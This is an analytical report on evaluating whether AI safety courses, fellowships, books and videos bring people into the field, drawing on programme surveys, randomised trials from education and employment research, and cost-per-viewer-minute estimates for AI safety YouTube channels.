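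The share could also be higher. The other 85 had tentative plans to enter the field, and BlueDot counts all of them as people who found good roles sooner or did better in them because of the course. But many people with tentative plans never carry them out. If one in five of the 85 would have given up without the course, then it brought another 17 people into the field, and the share rises to 11%.

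The study's main strength is its use of application forms, which recorded people's plans in January 2022, so it didn't have to rely on what they remembered in 2024. The forms are still weak evidence of what applicants would have done without the course. Someone who applies for a course on AI alignment already has some interest in it, whatever career plans they list. ChatGPT also came out between the application and the follow-up, and might have drawn some of the 20 into the field by itself. BlueDot kept no reliable attendance records that year, so it couldn't check whether the people who changed direction had attended more sessions than the rest.

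BlueDot staff could have looked up the rejected applicants in the same way as the participants and used them as a comparison group, since about 108 applications did not lead to an offer. Suppose 15% of those applicants had started working on AI safety by 2024, against 31% of the participants. The 16-point gap would probably overstate the course's effect, since BlueDot had presumably turned down the weaker applicants. But if the rejected applicants had started working on AI safety at nearly the same rate as the participants, it would have been hard to believe that the course had much effect.

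A funder's cost per person depends heavily on which row is used. The course cost about £150,000 in total, which is £1,200 for each person working in AI safety in 2024, or £7,500 for each of the 20. Both figures are much less than a year's salary.

How much the 85 matter depends on how long a funder expects AI safety work to be useful. Suppose the course moved each of them forward by a year (BlueDot doesn't give a figure). Over 30-year careers, the 20 would contribute 600 years of work that wouldn't otherwise have happened, and the 85 would contribute 85. If the funder thinks only the next five years count, the 20 would contribute 100 years and the 85 would still contribute 85. Kidd, of MATS, is close to this second view. He expects AI to match humans within a few years, and says MATS mainly exists to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, rather than to be the only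 reason they get hired.

### What alumni of MATS and AI Safety Camp report

MATS surveyed its alumni in 2024, and 72 people answered. MATS reports that 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. On a separate question about timing, 10% said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months.

These answers are weak evidence about careers. A person who would have worked in AI safety anyway could truthfully answer that a particular paper wouldn't exist, and the most common kind of publication was a LessWrong post. "Possibly" is also easy to agree to. MATS doesn't report how many people chose it over "probably", so the share who chose "probably" could be anywhere up to 78%.

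Thomas-Walters, who published an audit of 17 talent programmes in 2026, points out that 30% of alumni in the same survey said they would have taken part without a stipend. She argues that people this motivated are the most likely to have got into alignment research without help, so MATS may be measuring how well it selects people and reporting that as the programme's effect. Her worry is reasonable, but being willing to work for free doesn't get anyone a mentor, and the other 70% wanted to be paid.

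A few alumni described effects that MATS presumably didn't intend. One said the experience made them feel they had no place in the AI safety community and slowed their involvement. Another probably wouldn't have gone into technical research without MATS, and wasn't sure the change was for the better.

AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into small teams that spend a few weeks on a research project with a mentor. Its organisers commissioned an assessment from Arb Research, a consultancy whose directors had attended the camp. For the assessment, Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin (2024) used a survey and a search of public records, and the two methods produced very different results.

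The search covered 101 people from three of the camps and found 21 who had published on AI since the camp but not before it, not counting the camp project itself. Removing those with earlier research experience in AI or related fields left eight who had plausibly changed direction because of the camp. In the survey, four of 24 respondents (17%) said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. Eight more said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking.

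Depending on the method, the camp converted 21%, 17% or 8% of its participants. The lowest estimate is 1.6%, or four of all 249 participants, which assumes that the camp converted nobody who didn't answer the survey. Holton and Yagudin preferred the 8% estimate and settled on a range of 5–10%, with 70% confidence. The 8% estimate is based on only eight people, so chance alone could move it to anywhere between about 4% and 15%.

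The bigger problem is that beginners who want to do research tend to publish something eventually. Someone with no papers before the camp and one paper three years later could have done the same without attending, as Holton and Yagudin acknowledge. Holton had expected to find almost no one whose direction had changed, but found several clear cases.

They also calculated the cost per new researcher. If the camp spends $60,000 to $300,000 a year on 100 people and turns 5–10% of them into new researchers, each one costs between $6,000 and $60,000. The summary gives only the two middle estimates, $12,000 and $30,000.

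Going by the camp's 8% and BlueDot's 6%, a cheap introductory programme may be decisive for about one participant in fifteen. The agreement between the two figures is weak evidence, though, because in both cases evaluators looked at people who had ended up in the field and judged from their past whether they seemed to have been heading there.

### A model that assumes the answer

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, tried to compare several student programmes using a common unit, the *quality-adjusted research year*. This is a year of work done now by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making models harder to fool). Work counts for less if it is done by a PhD student, is further in the future or is less relevant. A programme's benefit is the number of these years its participants would produce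 with it, minus the number they would produce without it.

The Center's simplest example is a $200,000 programme for ten undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and 58 years of work ahead. They would all work on adversarial robustness with the programme and on topics irrelevant to safety without it. The programme therefore adds an expected 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 research years per student, or 11.6 in total, which is 58 per million dollars.

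The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that none of the students would have moved to adversarial robustness anyway. If half would have, the benefit halves to 5.8 research years. The Center chose zero for illustration, but its estimates for real programmes also rely on guesses, by its own staff and by practitioners, about what participants would otherwise do. It did not follow similar students who hadn't taken part.

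The full model gives 340 research years per million dollars for undergraduate research stipends, 140 for a student group at a top university, 19 for a summer course that the Center used to run, and 4.7 for the Atlas Fellowship, which was for high-school students. Paying a very able scientist to work on a safety topic for a year scores 170. The low score for the Center's own course suggests that it wasn't just promoting itself.

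But the inputs are rough. The Center says most came second-hand "following a short moment of thought", and it hadn't discussed the Atlas inputs with the people who ran Atlas. In the model, a professor counts as ten research scientists and a PhD student as a tenth of one, and research done a year from now is worth 20% less than research done today. Switching between two plausible opinions about which topics matter can change a programme's result a thousandfold, far more than the roughly 72-fold gap between the best and worst student programmes. The Center published its code so that people who disagree can put in their own numbers, which is probably the best use of the model.

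### Seventeen programmes without a comparison group

None of the 17 programmes in Thomas-Walters's audit had published a comparison of its participants with people who didn't take part. She used AI to search for what each programme had reported, then checked every figure against the live web page. She specialises in evaluation, is new to AI safety and had no stake in any of the programmes.

Her method can find only public evidence. Kidd replied that Coefficient Giving had carried out several detailed internal investigations of MATS and never released them, and that he expected it had done the same for its other large grantees. He didn't say whether any of these investigations used a comparison group. The audit found nothing that outsiders can check, but better evidence could exist in private files.

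She overstates how much programmes rely on asking participants when she writes that every programme that mentions a counterfactual does so. BlueDot also used application forms from 2022, and the AI Safety Camp assessment used publication records. Neither is a comparison group, so her main finding stands. Her suggestion that the richest programmes are the least rigorous is less well supported. Kidd pointed out that AI Safety Camp had commissioned its assessment after struggling to raise money, and that MATS, the best funded of the 17, publishes a lot of data.

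Thomas-Walters also notes that hardly any programme tries to find out whether the employer would otherwise have hired somebody just as good. If so, the fellowship has changed who does the work but not how much gets done, even if the fellow would never have got a job without it. The only partial exception she found was 80,000 Hours, which says that in 15 of its headhunting placements, employers hired people they "weren't otherwise exploring".

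Whether someone would have come anyway matters more when there are plenty of applicants. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate by Weronika Żurek that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish research programmes in 2026, while the field remains short of experienced mentors and managers. When MATS asked alumni in a 2025 survey what the programme had done for them, the most common answer was better research or technical skills, with 32 mentions, but 30 people mentioned a stronger résumé and 21 a reference from their mentor. A résumé and a reference mostly help someone get a job ahead of another candidate rather than do it better, though they also make it easier for employers to tell who is good.

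### Why people's own accounts mislead

Most of the evidence about books, podcasts and videos comes from people who stayed in the field. Rose, in *Introduction & Takeaways*, describes Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey as mainly data about success stories, with very little on people who started towards this kind of work and turned back. Suppose a gloomy video persuades ten viewers to join AI safety but convinces fifteen others, who would have joined, that the situation is hopeless. The field would be five people smaller because of the video, but a survey of its members would only pick up the ten who joined.

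Memory can distort the answers in either direction. People who remember always having worried about AI will give the book they read at 19 too little credit, and people who have often told the story of the book may give it too much. Researchers can avoid this problem by using something people wrote at the time, as BlueDot did.

When several things contributed, people may credit the most recent one, or a famous book over an obscure video. Someone who watched a video, read LessWrong for two years, took a course and then did a fellowship will probably credit the fellowship, because a job followed it.

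Asking people directly what something did for them also encourages them to overstate its effect. James Fodor and Miles Tidmarsh (2024), who helped organise an effective altruism (EA) conference in Australia in 2023, tried to avoid this by never asking attendees what the conference had achieved. They surveyed attendees beforehand and again six months later about their behaviour and beliefs, including how high a priority they gave AI risk and when they had last listened to an EA podcast or applied for an EA job. They asked the same questions of people from EA mailing lists and groups who hadn't attended, and compared how attendees' and non-attendees' answers changed.

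The changes in the two groups did not differ significantly on 19 of the 20 measures. The exception was donations, which appeared to fall among people who stayed away, probably because several of them gave once a year and the second survey missed those donations. For most measures, Fodor and Tidmarsh could rule out effects larger than about 20%. By contrast, attendees usually report that these conferences did a lot for them.

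The study doesn't prove that the conference had no effect. Only 78 people completed it, including about 15% of attendees, and the two groups were quite different from the start. Attendees had an average of 12.9 friends in the movement, compared with 4.9 for the others. Someone on the team behind these conferences replied that the sample was too small, that the events are meant to produce concrete changes such as new jobs and collaborations, and that much of their value often comes from a few cases. If the weekend changed the lives of one attendee in ten, the study would have included about four of them.

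The same objection is even stronger for a video, which might change the plans of one viewer in 100,000. An evaluator looking for rare, large effects needs a huge sample or very good records.

### Comparing people on either side of the cut-off

Thomas-Walters proposes using records that selective programmes already have. Most of these programmes score their applicants and turn many away, and applicants just above the cut-off are usually much like those just below it. If those who just got in are much more likely to work in AI safety 18 months later than those who just missed, the programme is probably the reason. Statisticians call this a *regression discontinuity* design. It needs application scores, a clear cut-off and information on what both groups did afterwards, which evaluators can often find on LinkedIn. It also needs applicants' consent or some other legal basis for using their data,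 because they supplied it for a different purpose.

Comparing applicants just above and below a cut-off is difficult at MATS. For its summer 2026 programme, MATS let the 600 or so highest-scoring applicants go on to apply to mentors. That cut-off is clear, but mentors almost never picked anyone near the bottom of the 600, so comparing number 590 with number 610 would mean comparing two people who both missed the programme. It would be more useful to compare the 120 or so people who received offers with the 63 or so on the waiting list, but each mentor ranked candidates separately, so no single score decided who got in.

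The samples are also small. With 60 people on each side of the line, about half of whom would enter the field without MATS, the programme would need to raise that rate by roughly 25 percentage points for the comparison to have a good chance of detecting the effect. Pooling ten programmes of that size would lower the threshold to about eight points, provided they all used the same definition of working in AI safety. A funder could require them to do so. Coefficient Giving's *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026) announced about $13 million for 28 organisations that help people into high-impact careers, and Coefficient Giving says it is considering clearer standards for how such organisations track their results.

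Some rejected applicants also try again, and about a quarter of MATS applicants in that round had applied before. If a rejected applicant gets in a year later, or joins a rival fellowship, they count as a success for the comparison group, which makes the effect of MATS look smaller. It would help to measure how long people take to find their first AI safety job, and this would suit a programme whose main aim is speed.

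A cut-off study is most informative about borderline applicants. A commenter who has worked on ML4Good's bootcamps objected that such programmes exist mainly for the best few participants, who may achieve more than the rest put together. Thomas-Walters replied that those people were also the most likely to have entered the field without the programme, but neither had data. The study also compares only people who have already applied, so it can't show how much a book or video contributed to their applying.

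### Giving out places, books and advertisements at random

Choosing participants at random deals with the problem that keen people seek things out. A fellowship could hold a lottery among applicants it can't rank against each other. Kidd is against randomising a MATS cohort, because mentors volunteer their time and want to choose whom they work with, and because a weaker cohort would be a serious loss if little time remains. A lottery for only the last few places would reduce that loss, but it would leave very few people to compare.

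Books are easier to randomise than places. An organisation with more requests than copies could choose recipients by lottery, record everyone who asked, and look up both groups a few years later. The trial would need to be large. Suppose one in 1,000 people who ask for the book would enter AI safety anyway, and the book doubles that. Each group would need about 23,500 people to give the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. A trial of that size may be feasible, since 80,000 Hours gave away 45,026 books in 2022 alone. If the starting rate were one in 10,000, each group would need about 235,000 people, and researchers would have to measure a more common outcome instead, such as applying to a course.

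Even a large trial would measure only the effect of sending the book, because some recipients wouldn't open it and some people in the control group would buy or borrow a copy. If a recipient passed the book on to a friend in the control group, the book would look less effective than it was. The result would also apply only to people who ask for free books about AI risk, who are not a typical audience.

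An organisation can choose where to advertise a video, though nobody can easily stop a chosen half of YouTube's users from seeing it. The organisation could divide its market into, say, 40 regions, pick 20 at random to get advertisements in March, and leave the other 20 until September. If applications to BlueDot rose over the summer in the first 20 regions but not in the rest, the advertisements would probably be responsible. The test requires only applicants' locations, so they don't have to remember the advertisement or click on a tracked link. If each region normally produced 25 applications over the summer, the campaign would have to raise them by about 18% to stand out from chance, and by more if applications in some regions also changed for other reasons.

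The comparison ends in September, when the other regions get their advertisements, and few viewers will have changed jobs by then. It also misses anyone who finds the video through a friend in another city or YouTube's recommendations, and these people could be most of a popular video's audience.

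## What is known from other professions

No randomised trial has tested whether a book, podcast or video brings people into AI safety work. In other fields, economists have run several trials of films, television and visiting speakers, mostly aimed at keeping young people in education or steering girls towards male-dominated subjects. The best-known claims about media and careers rest on weaker evidence, such as scientists' memories, enrolment trends and polls.

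### Scientists who remember a book

In 1944 the physicist Erwin Schrödinger published *What Is Life?*, a short book on how physics and chemistry might explain heredity. James Watson, Francis Crick and Maurice Wilkins, who later shared a Nobel Prize for work on the structure of DNA, all said the book helped turn them towards studying the molecular basis of life. Paul de Kruif's *Microbe Hunters* (1926), which tells the lives of Pasteur, Koch and other researchers as adventure stories, has a similar reputation among microbiologists for drawing people into the field.

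Watson was already studying biology when he read Schrödinger's *What Is Life?*, and Crick and Wilkins were physicists looking for a new subject around the end of the Second World War. The book seems to have led three scientists to the problem they worked on, much as *Superintelligence* did for Alex Turner, who was already doing a PhD in AI. These cases are poor evidence that a book can turn someone who isn't a scientist into one. They also don't show how often *What Is Life?* changed a scientist's direction, because nobody collected the memories of physicists who enjoyed it and stayed in physics.

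For *Eyeballs in the Fridge* (2010), Adam Maltese and Robert Tai analyzed 116 interviews with scientists and graduate students about what had first interested them in science. About 65% said their interest began before middle school, or before about age 11. Men more often described things they had done on their own, while women more often described something at school. If those memories are right, people who read a popular science book at 18 usually already like science. But the study had no comparison group, since it left out the many people who were interested in science as children but chose other careers.

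### *CSI*, *Top Gun* and Agent Scully

The "CSI effect" can refer to the claim that *CSI*, an American series about forensic investigators that began in 2000, filled university courses in forensic science, though the term usually means that jurors who watch crime dramas expect too much scientific evidence. Forensic science courses did multiply in the United States and Britain in the following years, but *CSI*'s share of that growth is unknown. Enrolment also depends on how many places universities offer, and DNA testing was making forensic science more important at the same time. Everyone could watch the programme, so there is no unexposed group to compare. There were also far fewer forensic jobs than students, so many of the students could not have found work in the field.

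The claim about *Top Gun*, the 1986 film about US Navy fighter pilots, is weaker. The most common version is that applications to become a naval aviator rose by 500% after the film came out. People who repeat the figure rarely give a starting number or a period, or cite a Navy document, and a recruiting office that went from two enquiries a week to twelve could truthfully report the same percentage. Without those details the 500% isn't worth using, though a smaller rise is quite possible. The Navy also decides how many pilots it trains, so a surge of applicants would have given it more people to choose from but not necessarily more pilots.

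Many women in science say they were inspired by Dana Scully, the doctor and FBI agent in *The X-Files*, a television series that first ran from 1993 to 2002. This is known as the "Scully effect". The Geena Davis Institute's *The "Scully Effect"* (2018) presents a survey of more than 2,000 American women over 25. The institute, which campaigns for better portrayals of women on screen, produced the report with an advertising agency's research arm and 21st Century Fox, the company behind the show. Nearly two-thirds of the respondents who worked in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) called Scully a role model, according to a press release, 3BL Media's *The Scully Effect*.

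That figure would be surprisingly high if it covered all of them, since only 68% of the whole sample had watched the series. It may cover only women who knew the character. Mental Floss's *The 'Scully Effect' Is Real* mentions a more basic problem, despite its title. The institute didn't ask women whether watching Scully had directly influenced their decision to go into science. Women who already liked science had more reason to watch a show about a scientist and to admire her, and some of the older respondents must have chosen their careers before 1993. The survey supports the claim that women in science liked Scully, but it can't show that she influenced their choice of career.

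### Trials of films and television

In October 2016, about 1,500 secondary school pupils in Kampala went to the cinema shortly before their national exams. An assistant drew a ticket from a bag for each pupil to decide which of two films they would see. One was *Queen of Katwe*, the true story of a girl from a Kampala slum who becomes a chess champion. The other was *Miss Peregrine's Home for Peculiar Children*, a fantasy that gave the comparison group an equally exciting day out. Riley (2021), in *Role models in movies*, then used school and exam records to follow both groups.

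The younger pupils, aged about 17, sat their exams a week later. Of those who had seen *Queen of Katwe*, 85% passed maths, compared with 73% of the others. Nearly all the benefit went to pupils who had done badly in a mock exam, and the failure rate among girls fell from 32% to 18%. The younger pupils' English marks and overall scores didn't change. The older pupils, who sat their exams a month after the film, improved their overall scores by 0.13 standard deviations, a large gain for an outing that cost $5 per pupil.

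Some effects seem to have lasted. Two years later, the younger pupils who had seen *Queen of Katwe* were six percentage points more likely to sit the final school exam, from a base of 27%. Among the older pupils, university admissions rose by six points from 30%. Girls accounted for most of both increases. These results are statistically much weaker than the maths result, and Riley calls the university figures for girls only suggestive.

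*Queen of Katwe* did not noticeably change what pupils chose to study. Those who saw it and stayed at school were no more likely to take maths, and Riley had no data on jobs. The trial is good evidence that a two-hour film can make discouraged pupils try harder at something they were already doing, which is different from recruiting them into a profession.

A television series in Tanzania, *Ruka Juu* ("Jump Up"), came closer to recruitment. It followed six young people who ran small businesses and competed for a cash prize over 11 weekly episodes in 2011. In the study *Teaching Through Television* (2020), Bjorvatn, Cappelen and colleagues paid final-year pupils at 21 schools in Dar es Salaam to watch the series and pupils at 22 other schools to watch a weekend film instead. More than 2,000 pupils took part.

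A few weeks after the series ended, its viewers were more interested in starting a business but had learned very little about how to run one. Eight months later, their pass rate in the final exam was about 20 percentage points lower than the comparison group's 65.5%. Two of the six contestants had dropped out of school and succeeded anyway, so some viewers may have concluded that school didn't matter much.

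Almost two years after the series, the researchers surveyed about 280 of the pupils again. In the comparison group, 26.9% had started a business. The figure for viewers was 5.7 percentage points higher, but with so few people the true effect could have been anything from a fall of 5 points to a rise of 17. *Ruka Juu* would have looked like a success if judged by viewers' enthusiasm, because the harm showed up only in the school records. Bjorvatn and colleagues also doubt some of that enthusiasm, since pupils who had been paid to watch a show about business could guess which answers the researchers hoped for.

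Few trials of media track whether people go on to get jobs. *Encouraging Female Graduates to Enter the Labor Force* (Ahmed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2023) is one that did, with 2,499 women in their final year at public colleges in Lahore. Half watched a 10-minute video about women from similar backgrounds who had jobs, then briefly discussed it with a member of the research team, who went over the main messages again three months later. The other half watched an unrelated video. Everyone received information about a job search website.

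The women who saw the role models did not look for jobs more than the other women at any point, and they were no more likely to be working after 9, 12 or 15 months. At 18 months, just after Pakistan's first Covid lockdown, their employment rate was 4.7 percentage points higher than the other group's rate of 20.1%, though the researchers could reach only about 65% of the sample by then. Almost all of that difference came from women in poorer families, which were more likely to have lost their main income. The video may have helped women who suddenly needed to earn, or the one positive result in four could be partly luck.

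Viewers still remembered the names and jobs of the women in the video after 18 months. In a survey of only the viewers with jobs, many could have described the video in detail and might well have credited it, although for most of that period it had no measurable effect on whether viewers worked. Surveys that ask people in AI safety what influenced them have the same weakness. In Lahore, 84% of the women already wanted to work after graduating, and many expected trouble with travel or with permission from their families, so lack of motivation wasn't the main obstacle there either.

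### Trials of people in a classroom

The strongest results on what students choose come from in-person visits. *Gender Differences in the Choice of Major* (Porter and Serra, 2020) describes an experiment at Southern Methodist University in Texas, where few women took economics degrees. Two female economics students interviewed former students and picked the two they found most inspiring, both women. One had worked for a charity in Nicaragua and then in the toy and sweet businesses, and the other was a senior marketing director. In spring 2016, each gave a 15-minute talk, with questions, to four introductory economics classes chosen at random from ten.

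Porter and Serra compared the change since the previous year in those four classes with the change in the other classes. The visits raised the share of women who went on to major in economics by 8 percentage points, from 9%, and had no effect on men. The extra women seem to have come mainly from the humanities, not from science or business. The effect lasted, since the data on majors come from university records from January 2019, nearly three years after the visits.

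But 8 points amounts to only about ten extra women, since the four classes had 339 students, of whom 38% were women. With only ten classes to assign, the visited ones also started with fewer women, more first-year students and slightly lower grades than the others. Porter and Serra adjusted for these differences, but an effect that nearly doubles the share of women in economics should be tested again.

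In a later study at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, *The impacts of same and opposite gender alumni speakers*, Patnaik, Pauley and colleagues (2024) found that short talks by male and female graduates raised enrolment in the next economics course by 1.7 to 2.1 percentage points, or 9–12%. Students responded more to speakers of their own sex. According to the abstract of an earlier version, reprinted by the economics blog Marginal Revolution, female speakers raised women's enrolment by 40%. That is the fairest figure to compare with the Texas study, where women's enrolment in the next course roughly doubled. The Wisconsin effect was in the same direction but less than half the size. The two Texas speakers were unusually charismatic, which may explain some of the difference. The rest may be because the Texas study was small and its result happened to come out high.

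*How Effective are Female Role Models in Steering Girls towards STEM?* (Breda, Grenet and colleagues, 2023) describes the largest trial, which took place in 98 high schools around Paris in 2015–16, with 19,451 pupils. Fifty-six women with scientific careers each visited several classes for an hour. They showed two three-minute videos about stereotypes in science, but spent most of the time talking about their own work and answering pupils' questions. In each school, half the participating classes received a visit.

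Among girls in the final year who were already specialising in science, the share who entered a selective STEM course the next autumn rose by 3.1 percentage points, from 11%. The increase came from girls who were good at maths. The share entering any STEM degree rose by 2 points, from 28.9%, which could be chance, so the visits mainly changed which kind of science or other degree girls chose. The effects on boys were small and could also be chance. Breda and colleagues estimate that, overall, about one girl changed course for every two classes visited.

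Pupils two years younger also came away with a better opinion of scientific careers, but were no more likely to choose the science track. Most strong pupils, including girls, already chose that track, so a visitor could change little. The visits didn't make pupils in either year group enjoy science more. One unwanted effect was that more pupils agreed that women don't really like science after hearing how few women work in it.

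The results differed greatly by type of visitor. Thirty-five of the women worked for L'Oréal, the cosmetics company whose foundation ran the programme, and the other 21 were doctoral or postdoctoral researchers. Visits by L'Oréal staff raised girls' entry to selective STEM courses by 5.4 percentage points, while visits by researchers had no detectable effect. Both groups had the same two videos, so the videos alone evidently did little. The women chose which schools to visit, and L'Oréal staff went to more private schools, so some of the difference may be due to the schools. L'Oréal staff, with permanent, better-paid jobs in industry, may also have made a life in science look more attractive than researchers on short contracts could. Pupils also thought the researchers put more emphasis on how few women there are in science.

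Written information may be a poor substitute. Researchers at Oregon State University studied mass emails that told introductory economics students about careers and pay. The emails may have widened the gap between men and women that they were meant to narrow, according to Women in Academia Report's *Oregon State University Scholars Explore How to Get More Women Students* (2021).

### What carries over to AI safety

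The trials of media and the trials of visitors measured different things, and most stopped well short of a career:

| Trial | What people saw | Last outcome measured | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riley | One film | Sitting the final school exam, two years later | Up 6 points from 27% |
| Bjorvatn and colleagues | 11 television episodes | Starting a business, almost two years later | No clear change |
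| Ahmed and colleagues | A 10-minute video and short discussions | Having paid work, 18 months later | Up 4.7 points from 20.1%, after no effect earlier |
| Porter and Serra | Two 15-minute talks | Majoring in economics, nearly three years later | Women up 8 points from 9% |
| Patnaik and colleagues | Short talks by graduates | Taking the next economics course | Up about 2 points |
| Breda and colleagues | A one-hour visit with two short videos | Entering a selective STEM course, the next autumn | Final-year girls up 3.1 points from 11% |

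*Ruka Juu* is the closest match to AI risk media, because it promoted an occupation and the researchers checked whether viewers took it up. It raised interest, but the number of viewers who acted on it did not clearly rise. The visits did change what some students chose, which fits Asya Bergal's suggestion that meeting people gets others to consider a new career seriously. But no trial here tested a film against a visitor on the same audience and outcome, and American students choosing a major could easily respond differently from Tanzanian teenagers with no capital.

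Timing may account for some of the successes. The pupils in Kampala had an exam within weeks, and the French girls had to apply to university that spring. Anyone persuaded by a visitor could act by choosing a different option on a form they had to fill in anyway. In France, visits in November and December seem to have worked better than visits in January and February, when more pupils had made up their minds, though that difference could be chance. A graduate who has just read *Superintelligence* has no such form to fill in, and must find out that courses and fellowships exist, apply, and perhaps leave a job.

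The people who responded most were often those with reason to think a path was closed to them, such as girls who were failing maths or women choosing among degrees that mostly men take. A film about someone like them could change that belief in two hours. Some potential AI safety researchers have a similar doubt. A biologist or a civil servant, for example, may assume that the field is only for mathematicians. *Superintelligence* does little to change that assumption, because it presents an argument about a danger rather than describing anyone's working life. The 80,000 Hours interview with Olsson and Ziegler about their careers is much closer to the talks in Texas, although its listeners can't ask questions.

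People choose to read a book and may spend 15 hours on it, far longer than any of these students spent with a film or a visitor. The pupils in Kampala and Paris had to watch or listen whether they were interested or not. This makes the trials more reliable for measuring cause and effect, but less informative about people who seek a subject out.

The percentage-point effects can't carry over to AI safety. An increase of three girls in every hundred is possible when 11 in every hundred would have entered a selective STEM course without a visit. If only one reader in 1,000 would otherwise enter AI safety, the same 28% proportional increase would raise that to 1.28 in 1,000, or about one extra recruit for every 3,600 readers. A randomised book giveaway would need roughly 228,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect that small.

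## What an hour of attention costs and is worth

Without such trials, producers and funders mostly judge media about AI risk by how much time people spend on it. Time is a better measure than views because some viewers leave after a few seconds, and it allows rough comparisons between articles, podcasts and films. 80,000 Hours counts the time people spend on its website, podcast, videos, books and audio articles as "engagement hours", which rose from 445,955 in 2022 to 578,733 in 2024. The total excludes advising calls, although an hour with an adviser probably does more for someone's career than an hour of listening.

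Engagement hours also don't show who was watching. Ten hours could come from ten newcomers or from one enthusiast who already works in the field. Michaël Trazzi (2025) suggests in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* that people who watch AI safety videos on YouTube tend to subscribe to all the channels. If so, the channels' combined totals count many of the same people several times.

### A price per quality-adjusted minute

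In September 2025, Marcus Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, tried to put a price on attention that takes the audience and the message into account. Abramovitch worked on it with Austin Chen of Manifund, a platform that funds projects including AI safety videos. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute (QAVM):

QAVM = views × video length × share watched × audience quality × fidelity × alignment of message

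The first three terms give the minutes people watched. The other three are ratings:

- *Audience quality* is 1 for a random person anywhere in the world, and higher for people who are influential, very able or at a turning point in their careers. Most audiences score between 1 and 10.
- *Fidelity* covers how important the message is and how well it gets across. The average video by Rob Miles scores 1, so a video scores 0.5 if two minutes of it are worth one minute of Miles.
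- *Alignment* runs from −1 to 1 and depends on the rater's aims. Someone who mainly wants viewers to take up AI safety careers might give 0.5 to a video calling for a pause in AI development.

Dividing QAVM by the cost of the videos gives QAVM per dollar. For Miles, Abramovitch multiplied each video's views by its length, assumed that people watched 33% on average, and got 31.6 million minutes. Abramovitch guessed that the videos cost $100,000 a year for ten years, or $1 million, which makes 31.6 minutes per dollar. Abramovitch rated Miles's audience at 12 and the other two factors at 1, so the channel scores about 379 QAVM per dollar.

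Good channels generally yielded about 150–300 quality-adjusted viewer minutes (QAVM) per dollar, or two and a half to five hours. Abramovitch compared this with buying attention directly. Paying YouTube to promote an existing video costs about 3 cents for 15 seconds of viewing, or about 8 minutes per dollar. A 30-second Super Bowl advertisement also buys about 8 minutes per dollar, or 24 if each minute is given triple value because the audience is mostly American. Paying people the average world income to sit and watch would buy 10 minutes per dollar.

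These comparisons overstate the channels' advantage, because the advertising figures of 8 and 10 are plain minutes, while the channels' 150–300 includes ratings. In plain minutes, Miles's channel delivers about four times as much per dollar as YouTube promotion. The rest of its lead comes from the rating of 12 for its audience. However, the advertising prices leave out the cost of making the content being advertised.

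### Corrections from the creators

Several of the creators replied to the EA Forum version of the analysis, Abramovitch and Chen's *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* (2025). Trazzi, who posts short clips about AI risk on TikTok, objected that the analysis had undercounted the clips' viewing time by a factor of ten. Trazzi also objected that it had counted $24,000 in costs, when Trazzi had done only four weeks of work on a Manifund grant at $2,000 a week. With both corrections, the clips' figure rose from 18 per dollar to 389.

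Abramovitch defended the cost figure and raised it to $26,000, because Trazzi had been posting for 13 weeks, some of them unpaid. The other creators' unpaid time also counted as a cost, since otherwise a channel could improve its score by not paying anyone. Trazzi accepted the $26,000 but disputed the viewing time. People had watched 4.15 million minutes over the 13 weeks, or 160 minutes per dollar.

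Trazzi first called the 18 and the 389 quality-adjusted, but later compared the same 18 with 160, a figure for unadjusted minutes. The 160 still has to be multiplied by the quality ratings. Abramovitch gave the clips a combined rating of about 0.1, which would reduce it to 16. Trazzi's own ratings multiply to about 1, which leaves it at 160. The choice of rater therefore changes the clips' score tenfold, slightly more than the ninefold change from correcting the data.

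Miles had corrections as well. YouTube's records showed 46.4 million minutes on Miles's channel, about half as much again as the estimate. Miles asked an AI research tool to add up the grants and got about $300,000, less than Miles remembered. The analysis had also left out Miles's appearances on Computerphile, a popular computer science channel, which Miles put at another 97 million minutes using Abramovitch's method. Keeping the rating of 12 throughout, the score depends on which of these corrections one accepts:

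| What counts | Minutes | Cost | Minutes per dollar | QAVM per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abramovitch's estimates | 31.6 million | $1 million | 32 | 379 |
| YouTube's records for the channel | 46.4 million | $1 million | 46 | 557 |
| The same, with grants as the only cost | 46.4 million | $300,000 | 155 | 1,856 |
| The same, with Computerphile added | 143.7 million | $300,000 | 479 | 5,747 |

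The second row is probably the fairest. Chen replied that the $1 million was meant to include the pay Miles gave up, in line with the rule for Trazzi. Adding Computerphile's minutes without its costs overstates Miles's cost-effectiveness, but leaving them out ignores most of the time people have spent watching Miles talk about AI.

Abramovitch subtracts a channel's income from advertisements and sponsors from its cost, since donors don't have to pay for what sponsors cover. The podcast Cognitive Revolution cost an estimated $750,000 over two years and brought in $500,000, so its score is three times what it would be on the full cost. If it broke even, its net cost would be zero and its score infinite. This may be reasonable for a donor deciding where a grant is needed, but a higher score due to income doesn't mean that the podcast's listeners are more likely to change careers.

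### Why Miles's viewers count for so much

The rating of 12 comes largely from conversations. Abramovitch asked roughly 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched or liked. Four worked in AI safety, and the rest were mostly people Abramovitch met over three days at Mox, a community space in San Francisco, and at a regular social event. Everybody named Miles first, and three people said they worked in AI safety because of Miles's videos. For comparison, Abramovitch rated the audience of Rational Animations, a channel of animated explainers, at 4.

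Trazzi thought the question favoured Miles, who for about eight years was almost the only person making videos of this kind under their own name. Being well known among people in San Francisco who care about AI is also weak evidence of who Miles's average viewer is, who may be a teenager in Leeds. Abramovitch replied that many of Miles's viewers are young people who came from Computerphile and like technical problems, the audience people in AI safety most want to reach. Trading firms pay a lot to advertise to similar audiences, and Abramovitch thought 12 might be too low.

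Both have a point. An audience of computer science students is plausibly worth several times as much to a recruiter as a random one. But Miles's channel has had ten years to produce people who credit him with their careers, while AI in Context, the 80,000 Hours channel that opened in July 2025, could hardly have produced any by September, however good its audience was. If Miles's audience were given the same rating as Rational Animations' audience, his score would fall from 379 to 126, below the range for good channels.

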